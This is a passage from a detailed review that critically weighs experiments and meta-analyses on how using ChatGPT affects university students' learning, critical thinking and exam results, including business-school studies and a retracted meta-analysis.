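Checking one's own work is part of metacognition, which means monitoring and directing one's own thinking and is close to what the Delphi panel called self-regulation. In *Beware of metacognitive laziness*, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied metacognition by recording what 117 university students did during a writing task. They randomly assigned the students to get help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing analysis tools, or to get no extra help.

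The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but these students did not gain significantly more knowledge of the topic than the others and were no better at applying it to something new. The four groups were about equally motivated after the task, but they differed in how often and in what order they did things such as planning, rereading and evaluating. Fan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may make students dependent on it and trigger "metacognitive laziness", in which they leave this monitoring to the AI.

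The term "metacognitive laziness" is used much more widely than the evidence supports. The researchers inferred the laziness from patterns of on-screen activity, which can look the same whether a student is thinking or doing nothing. Skipping a step may also be sensible, since a student who gets a list of specific faults from ChatGPT has less need to reread the whole essay looking for them.

The experiment clearly shows that an essay can get better without its author learning more. It does not show that ChatGPT users learned less. As far as the researchers could tell, they learned about as much as the others, but the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss. With roughly 29 students per group, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.75 SD or more.

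### A week after the last essay

Researchers in Cairo measured the effects of ChatGPT after students had finished writing. In *Is ChatGPT Detrimental to Innovation?*, Hassan, Amin and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with nearly 100 final-year students at a public university. Over a month, each student submitted three graded essays, which one group wrote with ChatGPT and the other without it. The experiment took place before ChatGPT was legally available in Egypt, so the comparison group was less likely to be using it in secret.

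A week after the last essay, the students came to a laboratory for two games and a task that measured effort. According to EnterpriseAM, an Egyptian business news outlet, the game that measured innovation had players try to raise a street vendor's lemonade sales by changing things such as the drink's colour, the amount of sugar and the stand's position. Students who had written with ChatGPT were significantly less innovative in this game and significantly more willing to take risks in the other game. They also put less effort into the task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

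It is surprising that writing three essays could affect how people perform in a task about selling imaginary lemonade. Students who had just spent a month getting quick answers may have had less patience for trial and error, though that should have shown up most clearly in the effort task, where the result was inconclusive. It is also odd that students were more willing to take risks but experimented less, since trying an untested recipe is itself a risk. The finding needs to be repeated in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

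It is also unclear what the ChatGPT group did for its essays. Reviewers on PREreview, a platform for open reviews of preprints, recommended the paper for publication but asked whether these students could edit ChatGPT's text or had to submit it unchanged. If they had to submit it unchanged, the experiment compared students who wrote three essays with students who wrote none, which is more extreme than most AI use.

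The experiment did not measure critical thinking, although EnterpriseAM reported that the study suggests AI may be undermining it. Hassan's remarks on critical thinking in the interview come from teaching, not from the experiment. Hassan said that students' English has suddenly improved and that almost none of them say they have done the reading, which gives a lecturer reasonable grounds to worry.

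### Lower effort and lost ability

Results from these experiments are mixed on whether AI improves students' work. Fan's students wrote better essays with it, while the students in Madrid did far worse on their case. The results on effort are more consistent. People who write with a chatbot usually report less effort, and in several experiments they also produced thinner arguments or remembered less of what they had submitted. Laboratory conditions may exaggerate these effects. Some of Kosmyna's participants complained that they were short of time, and a student with 20 minutes and no grade at stake has good reason to let ChatGPT do the writing.

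Less effort in one session doesn't mean that a student has lost any ability. Kosmyna's fourth session came closest to testing later unaided writing, but it had only 18 participants, reused an old topic and had no group that kept the same tool.

Effort still matters over a whole degree. A student who hands over 40 case analyses to AI misses a great deal of practice, and no experiment that lasts an afternoon or a few months can measure the cumulative effect.

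## Experiments that test students after the AI is taken away

Researchers can test whether using AI has weakened students' abilities by having some students do an assignment with AI and others do it without, then testing both groups without AI. These experiments have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they gave students different amounts of time and tested different things.

### Why unaided tests are the fairest check

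Marks for work done with AI are a poor guide to what students know. If students who write alone average 65 and students who write with a chatbot average 75, the chatbot users might know more, or they might know much less and have gained 20 marks from its help. Researchers can find out which is true by giving both groups the same test without AI.

These experiments also need a comparison group, because students forget material whether or not they use AI. At Middlebury College in the United States, students who had studied a topic without AI answered about 57% of questions correctly the same day and 50% of a second set a week later. Researchers who tested only AI users would probably have seen a similar drop and might have blamed the AI.

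Unaided tests have drawbacks too. People used to a tool may do badly at first without it because the task feels unfamiliar, which may explain the results of Kosmyna's fourth session. The tests also don't measure what students learned about working with AI, such as how to spot its mistakes. But they are the most direct way to check whether AI has left students less able to work alone.

### A week after one essay

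The Middlebury figures come from the experiment that Contractor and Reyes ran in spring 2025. Students studied blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. One group had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) already open on their computers. The other group could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, but not AI. The essay questions required analysis, such as deciding which of three barriers to carbon capture matters most and why.

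Everyone then took a five-question multiple-choice test without help. About a week later, 205 of the 211 students returned and, again without help, answered ten more questions and wrote a 20-minute essay on a new question about the same topic. The researchers had not told them to expect this, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD). A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD). The true effect after a week could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8 points, so it is unclear how much of the gain lasted, but access to AI is very unlikely to have lowered the later scores by much.

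The AI group also wrote better essays unaided. On a scale of 0 to 10, their essays scored 0.43 points higher for evidence and examples and 0.38 higher for style and clarity. Overall quality was 0.33 points higher, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The scores combine ratings from an AI model and from human graders who did not know which students had used AI. The essays required students to compare options and defend a choice, which is closer to critical thinking than answering multiple-choice questions. However, the students had studied the same topic a week earlier, so the essays can't show whether they would reason better about a new one.

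These figures come from an October 2026 revision. Contractor and Reyes had published somewhat different ones in July.

| Result | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain on the first test | 6.7 points (0.27 SD) | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Gain a week later | 5.1 points (0.27 SD) | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
| Share of the gain that lasted, in points | 76% | 54% |
| Students who used AI when allowed | 68% | 70% |
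| Clearest gains in the unaided essay | Style, relevance | Evidence, style |
| Augmentation users, as a share of AI users | 49% | 61% |
| Automation users | 32% | 9% |
| Users who did both | 8% | 27% |

Nobody retook a test between July and October, so the changes must come from how the researchers prepared, graded and analysed the same data. The gain measured a week later was statistically significant in the July results but narrowly missed the usual threshold in the October results. Because the result changed this much without new data, it is only a rough estimate.

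The share of the gain that lasted is even less certain, because it depends on whether scores are measured in percentage points or standard deviations (SDs). The July figures give 76% in points (5.1 ÷ 6.7) but about 100% in SDs. The October figures give 54% in points and about 75% in SDs. Neither unit is clearly right, because the two tests had different questions and different spreads of scores. The tests were also short, and in the October version the average gain was less than half a question on each (0.36 on the first and 0.39 on the second).

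### What the gain per user assumes

About 30% of the students who were allowed to use ChatGPT didn't use it. If access made no difference to those students, the ones who did use it must have gained more than the group average of 7.2 points. Dividing 7.2 by 0.70 gives just over 10 points per user, and the July figures give 9.9 (6.7 ÷ 0.68). This estimate applies only to students who chose to use ChatGPT, so a university that required everyone to use it might get a different result.

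The calculation also assumes that access raised scores only through use of the AI during study, but it may also have raised them through cheating. Supervisors caught 2.9% of the students without AI breaking the rules on the first test, and access to AI raised this rate by 5.6 percentage points. In a later survey, 1% of students without AI admitted using forbidden help, and access raised that rate by 9.6 points. These increases may be partly because students with access already had ChatGPT open on their screens.

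Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain on the first test. Leaving out students whom supervisors caught cheating lowers the gain from 0.28 to 0.24 SD, but leaving out those who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15 SD. In the second session, a week later, supervisors saw no cheating and no student admitted any, so the smaller gain on that test is better evidence of learning.

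The AI group did not think they had learned more than the others. After the second test, they guessed that access to AI had raised their score by 3.0 points, close to the actual gain of 3.9. Students who had studied without AI overestimated its effect, guessing that it would have raised their score by 25.5 points.

In the July version, students in the bottom quarter by grades or admissions test scores gained only about 0.05 SD on the first test, while the largest gain in any quarter was 0.40 SD. Each quarter had about 50 students, so these estimates are very uncertain, but they don't suggest that chatbots will help weaker students catch up.

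### Explanations and finished essays

For the October version, a research assistant read the chat logs and sorted AI users into the groups in the table. On the test a week later, augmentation users scored 0.24 SD higher than students without AI, students who had used AI both ways scored 0.28 SD higher, and automation users scored 0.24 SD lower.

Automation users' first essays scored 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later scored 0.14 SD below. This is consistent with ChatGPT having written the first essays and taught the students very little.

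But there were only seven automation users. When an AI model sorted the same chats, it put 18 students in that group. The July version also used AI sorting, and its automation users scored 0.19 SD *above* the students without AI on the later test. That version placed students who had used ChatGPT in both ways into both groups, which probably made the groups look more alike. With so few students, even the direction of the result depends on how the chats are sorted.

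Even if the students were sorted more accurately, the comparison would not be fair, because they chose how to use ChatGPT. The automation users started with higher scores than the augmentation users and spent about 15% less time on the task. Students in a hurry to finish might have learned little with or without AI.

Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards augmentation raised later test scores, though two of those four involved secondary school pupils. In one of the remaining experiments, written guidance led university students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

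### Forty-five days after a presentation

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the opposite result. 120 business students at a large Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and told the others to use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search, but no AI. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test with 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance.

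The ChatGPT group could ask for explanations, examples and help with structuring the presentation. They received no training, only a short notice with instructions to check claims against independent sources, avoid copying text word for word and keep personal data out of the chat. The notice included nothing about learning or remembering the material, and the students didn't know they would be tested. Many students probably use ChatGPT in much the same way for coursework.

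Barcaui did not record how the students used ChatGPT, so they may have asked for explanations or for a finished script. No one checked whether the other group avoided AI. If some of that group secretly used it, the true gap could be larger than the one Barcaui found.

The ChatGPT users reported spending an average of 3.2 hours on the task, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusts for study time, the gap in test scores shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.65. Barcaui concludes that the shorter study time explains only part of the harm ChatGPT did to learning.

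This conclusion is weak for two reasons. ChatGPT probably caused the difference in study hours, so comparing students who studied equally long means comparing unusually hard-working ChatGPT users with unusually quick members of the other group. The adjusted gap is also much less certain than the paper suggests. Barcaui gives a plausible range of 0.19 to 1.11 points, but the paper's averages and standard deviations imply a range of roughly −0.4 to 1.7, which includes zero. The experiment gives some reason to believe that the ChatGPT users remembered less, but much less reason to believe that they would have remembered less after studying for the same number of hours.

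The test may also have covered a lot of material that students had never prepared. Each student presented one topic, but the questions covered the full set. Preparing a talk on AI ethics with ChatGPT should have little effect on what a student remembers about algorithms. But Barcaui also writes that all participants studied the same set of topics, so it is unclear how much of the test was on other people's presentations.

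Thirty-five of the 120 students missed the test. Both groups lost almost the same number, but different kinds of students may have dropped out of each. If the least motivated ChatGPT users stayed away, for example, the real gap might be larger.

Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. But the study didn't test students straight after the presentations, and the paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT users could have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

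*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found the same pattern over a shorter period among 55 programming students, who took a quiz on the code they had just submitted. Those who had worked with AI scored 41% and those who had worked without it scored 53%, and the gap was unchanged 48 hours later. As with the quoting test in Kosmyna's experiment, the gap may be partly because people remember less of what they did not write.

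### Practising cover letters

Lira and colleagues tested a writing skill rather than knowledge of a topic. They recruited adults online, most with degrees and many in their thirties or forties. Everyone first had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate.

In one experiment with 2,238 participants, some then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the five principles. Others rewrote it alone, and a third group did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a different letter without AI.

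People who had practised with AI wrote better unaided letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD on the same day and 0.41 SD a day later. They had also put in less effort, practising for an average of 3.7 minutes rather than 4.2 and pressing about a quarter as many keys. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill always grows with effort.

However, practising alone was a weak comparison, because a day later people who had done it wrote no better than people who had skipped the practice. The AI tool therefore outperformed about four minutes of almost useless practice. Spending a weekend on an essay and then getting comments from a tutor would be a much stronger comparison.

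In an experiment by Lira and colleagues, 2,997 participants wrote a letter alone and then improved it the next day with the AI tool, with a professional editor's comments and revisions, or with examples and tips they found on Google. On a new letter written without help, the AI group scored 0.20 SD higher than the editor group and 0.46 SD higher than the Google group.

The scoring probably favoured the AI tool. GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so it could have missed anything else people learned from the editors. When human readers chose which of two letters was more likely to earn an interview, the AI and editor groups tied. The AI group's letters still did slightly better than the Google group's, winning 51% of their comparisons, while the Google group's won 47%.

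In an experiment with 2,003 participants, people who only looked at an AI-rewritten letter learned just as much as people who practised with the AI. On the unaided test, they scored 0.37 SD above people who had practised alone. The AI had rewritten a letter supplied by the researchers, so the example was not tailored to the participants' own writing. A good model letter on paper might have taught them just as much.

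### From cover letters to arguments

The skills tested in these experiments overlap only partly with those needed for an argumentative essay. Participants improved letters that someone else had written, so they did not have to choose a position, look for evidence or answer an objection. All five principles are also easy to see in a finished letter. For example, a reader can tell that it is shorter and that the main point comes first.

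A student with an AI draft of the furniture case could learn similar things from it, such as putting the recommendation at the top and cutting the company history. Reasoning from the accounts is harder to learn this way, since a finished draft leaves out much of the thinking behind it. The cover letter results therefore probably apply to the style and structure of essays, which is consistent with the improved style of the unaided essays by Contractor and Reyes' students. The improvement in those students' use of evidence is more relevant to the quality of argument than anything in the cover letter experiments.

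Lira and colleagues also point out that their participants used AI only once. People may learn a lot from the first good rewrite they see, but the tenth might teach them very little, and by then they may have stopped reading closely. A more relevant experiment would have students work through several cases with AI and then analyse a new one alone, and would mark reasoning and style separately.

### Why the results clash

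The most important difference between Contractor and Reyes' experiment and Barcaui's is probably the time students spent on the task. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment at Middlebury, both groups worked for about 33 minutes and had little else to do. In Barcaui's experiment in Brazil, the ChatGPT users could stop when they liked, and they reported spending little more than half as long on the task as the other group.

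The two results seem compatible on a rough calculation. Barcaui's questions had five options each, so guessing every answer would score about 20%. The ChatGPT group scored 37.5 percentage points above that after 3.2 hours of study, or about 12 points per hour. The other group scored 48.5 points above it after 5.8 hours, or about 8 points per hour. These rates are only illustrative, because the students knew some of the answers beforehand and students usually learn more in the first hour of study than in the fifth. But AI may well help students learn more per hour while leading them to stop much sooner.

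*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, students took less time to finish the kinds of problems it could solve, but only when they were unsupervised. They also did worse in supervised tests on word problems, which ChatGPT can solve. This was not a randomised experiment, and other things about teaching changed after 2022. Still, it is hard to explain why students sped up only when unsupervised unless many of them were using AI.

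The delay before the test differed too. AI users were ahead after a day in Lira's experiments and after a week in Contractor and Reyes', but behind after 45 days in Barcaui's. This comparison can't establish whether early gains turn into losses, as the generation effect might suggest, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, students and study time, and none of them tested the same people both within a week and again after a month or more. There is little evidence of such a reversal within the experiments. Lira's AI users kept their whole lead for a day, and the lead in Contractor and Reyes' experiment shrank by an amount well within what chance could produce.

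The researchers also tested different abilities. Barcaui's students answered questions about AI, Lira's participants edited letters, and Contractor and Reyes' students recalled and discussed a topic they had already studied. None of them took an established critical thinking test such as the Watson-Glaser or had to analyse an unfamiliar case. So neither the harm Barcaui found nor its absence in the other two studies shows whether ChatGPT damages critical thinking.

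How people used the AI probably mattered as well, and studies outside universities suggest the same. Contractor and Reyes report that in a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), Turkish secondary pupils who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 0.19 SD below pupils without AI on an unaided exam, while pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those without AI. Contractor and Reyes also report that software developers in a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) did substantially worse on an unaided test if they had used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library.

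In mathematics and coding, a learner can get a correct answer from AI without understanding how to reach it. Lira's participants had AI rewrite the whole letter for them, yet they learned from the result. Automation may therefore do less harm when the finished text shows the skill the student is trying to learn.

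## Studies in business schools

Business students often learn by writing case analyses and recommendations. Cases rarely have a single right answer, which makes a plausible but shallow analysis hard to mark down.

Business students are among the heaviest users of AI. *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (Marken, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 57% of American college students used AI for coursework at least once a week. Students of business, technology and engineering used it most often. The same was true of management students in MIT's survey, although only 10% of people at the management school responded, the lowest rate of any MIT school.

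### An early study with a wide reach

Essien, Bukoye and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of AI text generators on critical thinking skills*, studied 107 postgraduates at UK business schools. They randomly chose 51 to use ChatGPT as a study aid and had the other 56 work without it. Both groups first answered 12 questions based on the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Only the ChatGPT group answered a second set afterwards.

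Average scores, apparently out of 5, rose most at the lower levels, from 3.15 to 4.07 for remembering and from 3.19 to 4.07 for understanding. They rose less for applying knowledge (from 4.15 to 4.42) and for creating something new (from 2.98 to 3.28).

It is unclear how far these scores measure skill. The questions were part of a single survey that mixed multiple-choice items with rating scales, and in which students also reported how they thought ChatGPT had affected their skills. Multiple-choice items can test whether students remember facts, but neither format is a good test of whether they can create something. If some of the scores are self-ratings, the students may have become more confident without becoming more skilled.

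Even if every question was a proper test, the study can't show that ChatGPT caused the gains. The comparison group never took the second test and might have improved just as much through ordinary study.

The published figures also conflict. The average for one recall question after using ChatGPT is 4.76 in one place and 4.07 in another. On a question about applying knowledge, the ChatGPT group averaged 4.50 before the experiment, higher than the 4.42 reported afterwards for the application level. The researchers treat this group's lead over the comparison group before the experiment as a sign of ChatGPT's impact, although the students had not yet started using it for the study.

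In written comments, 72 of 105 students said ChatGPT had helped their critical thinking. Of these, 53 said it showed them other viewpoints, and nine said they had learned to check facts because of its mistakes. But the ChatGPT group had only 51 members, so at least 21 of the 72 must have been in the group that worked without it. Those students may have been thinking of earlier use, since 60% of all participants had tried such tools before.

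Despite these problems, *The influence of AI text generators on critical thinking skills* has 209 citations in Scopus, a database of academic research. The University of Bristol's *Strategically integrating AI within Higher Education*, a policy brief based on the study, calls for national guidelines, national training for teachers and a national task force. The study doesn't justify these measures, though there may be other good reasons for all of them.

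### ChatGPT, training in reasoning, or both

An experiment at Bocconi University in Milan was ten times larger and kept its comparison groups to the end. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management during ordinary classes in November 2025. Each class got access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

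The training was a game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each cause should have its effect, and state when the claim would not hold. They saw worked examples and got feedback on every answer. Untrained students answered questions about the same city without examples or feedback.

Everyone then worked on a real problem from the university's merchandise shop. Its customers were mostly current students and their families, while more than 144,000 alumni bought very little. Students had to write about 180 words advising the shop on how to make alumni more aware of its products and more likely to buy them. The whole session lasted about 45 minutes.

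Twenty master's students graded the advice from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each text came from. Each text had three graders. Separately, AI models scored the reasoning and counted and compared the ideas.

| Result | Neither | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students | 249 | 256 | 197 | 351 |
| Average grade (1 to 5) | 2.24 | 2.14 | 3.07 | 3.04 |
| Explaining why ideas should work | 0 | +0.55 SD | −0.02 SD | +0.83 SD |
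| Stating when ideas might fail | 0 | +0.85 SD | +0.03 SD | +1.07 SD |
| Coherent logic | 0 | +0.15 SD | +0.45 SD | +1.08 SD |
| Number of ideas | 0 | +0.11 SD | +0.71 SD | +1.04 SD |
| Difference from other students' ideas | 0 | +0.47 SD | −0.05 SD | +0.47 SD |

The grades are simple averages. The other rows compare each group with the students who had neither ChatGPT nor training, after adjusting for differences such as degree programme.

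ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.83 points, or about one standard deviation. Training did not raise the average grade, but trained students explained their ideas better, were more likely to say when those ideas might fail, and came up with ideas that differed more from other students' ideas. Students who had both ChatGPT and training got higher grades and came up with more varied ideas.

ChatGPT brought students' advice closer to that of three experts (a marketing professor, a manager of the shop and a knowledgeable alumnus) without making the students' ideas more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, similarity to the professor's answer rose from about 0.78 to 0.81. This rise shows that the gap between novices and experts narrowed. The researchers' conclusion that ChatGPT closes the gap is too strong, because supporting it would require knowing how similar the experts'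 answers were to each other.

### What the graders rewarded

Answers with many concrete tactics scored higher under the grading rubric. One model answer that received top marks for awareness combined LinkedIn groups, reunions, anniversary campaigns, limited-edition collections and an alumni ambassador programme. An answer that proposed email, social media, special alumni designs and a newsletter received a 3. Chatbots are very good at producing lists like these. ChatGPT added about two ideas to the average answer, and the paper's estimates imply that these extra ideas account for roughly a quarter of the gain in grades.

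The rubric had no criterion for cost, for choosing between options, or for asking whether alumni wanted the products. A student could have argued that most alumni have no use for a university hoodie, and that the shop should test one product with recent graduates before spending more. This argument would show good critical thinking but would probably have earned a low grade.

Asirvatham and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar answers, those that explained mechanisms or stated when an idea might fail scored slightly lower, as did those with unusual ideas. The reasoning itself may not have lowered the scores, since in a 180-word answer, a sentence about when a plan would fail takes the place of another tactic. Either way, students who wanted a high grade had little reason to use what the training had taught them.

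The researchers also argue that ChatGPT improved the substance of the advice as well as its presentation. ChatGPT's advantage falls from 0.86 points to 0.36 when they adjust for the number of ideas, the reasoning and many features of the writing style. The remaining advantage could reflect better content or qualities of style that the researchers did not measure.

Graders agreed less about answers written without ChatGPT (about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about answers written with it (about 0.5). Their disagreement has little effect on averages across hundreds of students, but it would matter to a student whose thoughtful answer went to a grader who undervalued it.

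### No test without ChatGPT

The Bocconi experiment measured only assisted performance, because no student took a test without ChatGPT after using it. The researchers write that "we cannot say" whether students had learned anything from ChatGPT or had merely obtained better text. They could have found out by giving all four groups a new case a week later without access to AI.

OpenAI's summary of the experiment, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), states more confidently that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". But the researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't trace how students worked. If every student who had ChatGPT but no training had pasted in the case and submitted the reply, the results for that group could have looked much the same.

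There is better evidence that the trained students contributed something. ChatGPT alone did not lead students to say when their ideas might fail, but students who had both ChatGPT and the training said this more than any other group. They may have added these points themselves or told ChatGPT to add them, but either way they had to know what to include.

This doesn't mean the training had a lasting effect. Students wrote their advice minutes after the game, and the instructions told trained students to "remember the skills" they had just learned. The AI model also scored their reasoning on the same features that the game had taught. The greater variety of ideas is the more impressive result, because the game did not teach students to be original.

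Two of the experiment's authors work at OpenAI, a third did so while contributing, and a fourth was a paid contractor. OpenAI models also scored the reasoning and extracted the ideas, and an Anthropic model provided a second judgement in doubtful cases. A newer OpenAI model might favour the style of an older one, so the result for coherent logic deserves some caution. The grades are more trustworthy because the human graders did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

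A less obvious weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and there were only 13 classes. For example, three classes had ChatGPT without training, and an unusually good teacher in one of them would affect every student in that class. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if they had 50 separate groups, which probably makes the small effects look more certain than they are. But a gain of a whole standard deviation in grades is too large for this weakness to explain.

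### Flagged essays and exam marks

In *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance*, Wecks, Voshaar and colleagues (2024) followed students on an introductory accounting course at the University of Bremen in the winter of 2023–24. Unlike the Bocconi experiment, their study included an exam, but they had to guess which students had used AI. During the semester, students wrote essays on a case study to help them understand the material. After the final exam, the researchers ran the essays through ZeroGPT, an online AI detector, and counted students as AI users if it classified more than half of their text as AI-written.

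The detector flagged 59 of 193 students. Their exam marks were 9.0 points lower (out of 100) than the other students' marks, and 6.7 points lower after adjusting for school grades, attendance and several other differences. The average mark was 45 and the pass mark 41, so a gap this size could be the difference between passing and failing.

The number of students counted as AI users depends heavily on the cut-off. The share falls from 31% to 20% if the researchers count only students with more than 60% AI text, and rises to 41% if they count everyone above 40%. The gap in exam marks appears with all three cut-offs, and also with a second detector designed for German. In an anonymous survey, 30% of the 30 students who replied said they had used AI for the essay. This suggests the overall share is about right, but it can't show that the detector flagged the right students.

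Random mistakes by the detector would make AI look less harmful than it is. Suppose that 40 of the 193 students had used AI, and that the detector caught 30 of them but wrongly flagged 29 others. About half of the flagged students would be AI users, compared with 7% of the rest. If using AI lowered exam marks by 15 points, the flagged group would average only about 6.5 points lower than the rest.

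However, the detector's mistakes may not be random. Wecks and colleagues did not adjust for students' first language, so some of the gap could come from the detector wrongly flagging students who are less fluent in German and also do worse in exams. MIT's committee on AI in teaching called detection software "quite unreliable".

The sample may also be unrepresentative, since students who hand in an essay are probably more diligent than those who don't. Of the 572 students who filled in the first survey, 243 did not hand in an essay, 127 more did not take the exam, and nine had missing data. The researchers call the remaining 193 representative because they make up 38% of everyone who took the exam, but a large sample can still be biased.

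The gap was almost twice as large among students with good school grades as in the whole sample, and there was no clear gap among those with weaker grades. Wecks and colleagues argue that stronger students lose more because they would have learned more from writing the essay themselves. This is plausible, but each half of the sample had fewer than 100 students, so the difference between the halves is very uncertain.

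The researchers also looked at 27 students who had failed the exam a year earlier, when hardly anyone was using ChatGPT. The detector flagged the essays of 15 of them, and the other 12 improved more. But both groups did about equally well the second time, and the unflagged students had improved more only because they started from lower marks. Students with very low marks often improve more whatever they do, partly because some were unlucky or unwell the first time.

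Wecks and colleagues found an association with AI use, but their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that they measured an effect. Their findings point in the same direction as Barcaui's experiment with Brazilian business students, which is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned which students could use ChatGPT.

### Exams with AI, and classes for managers

Weaker students may benefit from AI when they can use it in the exam itself. *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, by Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues, used an experiment and interviews to study business school exams with little time and no clearly defined problem. With access to AI, low performers did better and high performers did worse, which narrowed the gap between them. The interviews suggest that low performers improved by copying the chatbot's output.

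If so, the higher marks don't show that these students had become better at analysis. For example, a strong student might earn 75 alone and a weak one 50, but with AI they might earn 70 and 62. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 8, although neither student had learned anything. A lecturer who saw only the marks earned with AI would struggle to tell which student needed help.

Other studies of management classes mostly measure work done with AI or students' reactions. In *Business Forecasting in Collaboration with Generative AI* (2025), Penn State undergraduates analysed a Harvard case on their own and then again with AI. The answers written with AI generally had more depth and structure, but the students already knew the case by then, so a second attempt would probably have been better even without AI. *Transformative Teaching in Management Statistics* (2026) describes lessons in which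 operations management students compared Excel with ChatGPT for statistical analysis. The students reportedly became more interested in the subject, which is useful but doesn't show how well they think.

In *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), Bray, a business school lecturer, describes letting a data analysis class use ChatGPT freely. His account concerns code, not prose. ChatGPT turned terrible quiz answers into slightly wrong ones more often than into right ones. By the end, the students could read code in the programming language R but could not write it unaided. One student wrote that adding ChatGPT to the course was valuable but "came at the cost of actually learning to code".

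Bray compared these students with earlier classes, not with a randomly chosen group. Some loss of coding skill was also foreseeable in a course designed to teach "coding with AI". Reading code may be enough for a manager who will always have the tool. That argument is harder to make for a manager who can read a recommendation but could not have worked out whether to close the shops.

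## What pooled reviews find, and how far to trust them

Experiments on chatbots and learning have found effects ranging from a clear gain to a clear loss, and researchers often try to settle such disagreements by pooling the results. Several pooled reviews report larger gains from ChatGPT than students usually get from a human tutor, but those figures now look doubtful.

### From many studies to one average

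In a meta-analysis, researchers convert each study's result into standard deviations (SDs) so they can combine, say, a 20-question quiz with an essay marked out of 100. They then average the results, giving more weight to more precise studies, which are usually larger. Suppose an experiment with 400 students finds a gain of 0.1 SD and another with 40 students finds 0.8 SD. The simple average is 0.45, but weighting by precision reduces it to about 0.16. Most reviews of AI use a "random-effects" model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies and therefore makes the weights more equal. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found that effects on programming students varied a great deal. With that much variation, the small study in our example would count almost three-quarters as much as the large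 one, and the average would be about 0.4. Many small, weak studies can therefore outweigh a few good ones.

### The large early averages

Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT. They reported average gains of 0.867 SD in learning performance, 0.456 in students' perceptions of their learning and 0.457 in higher-order thinking, according to a reanalysis of their data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 studies and found an overall average of 0.70, according to *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026). Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked only at university students and found an average of 0.961 for academic achievement. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) found a moderate benefit across 22 publications.

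Gains close to 1 SD are rare in education. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 SD, and another in which structured human tutoring raised results by 0.29 SD. It would be remarkable if access to a chatbot produced a gain three times as large as that from tutoring.

The evidence that ChatGPT improves thinking is also less direct than it sounds. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, describes Deng's finding as a rise in "higher-order thinking propensities", which are closer to the Delphi panel's dispositions than to its skills. Deng and colleagues also found that students using ChatGPT reported less mental effort, which could be a benefit or the first step towards the harm that offloading theorists predict.

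### A retraction

The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* quotes the publisher as saying that discrepancies "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis". 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* attributes the retraction to *Nature* in its headline, but the paper appeared in another Nature Portfolio journal.

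The preprint *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports many mistakes in extracting data from the original studies. Lawson and colleagues checked the 20 papers that Wang and Fan had included but Deng had not. They found one duplicate, one paper that its journal had already retracted, one with no control group, and one that was itself a meta-analysis.

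Researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times before it was retracted, according to *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a blog post by the education researcher Ben Williamson that the National Education Policy Center republished. Deng's review is still in print, but it did not independently support Wang and Fan's result, since it includes 31 of the 51 papers they reviewed.

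### Averages that mix two questions

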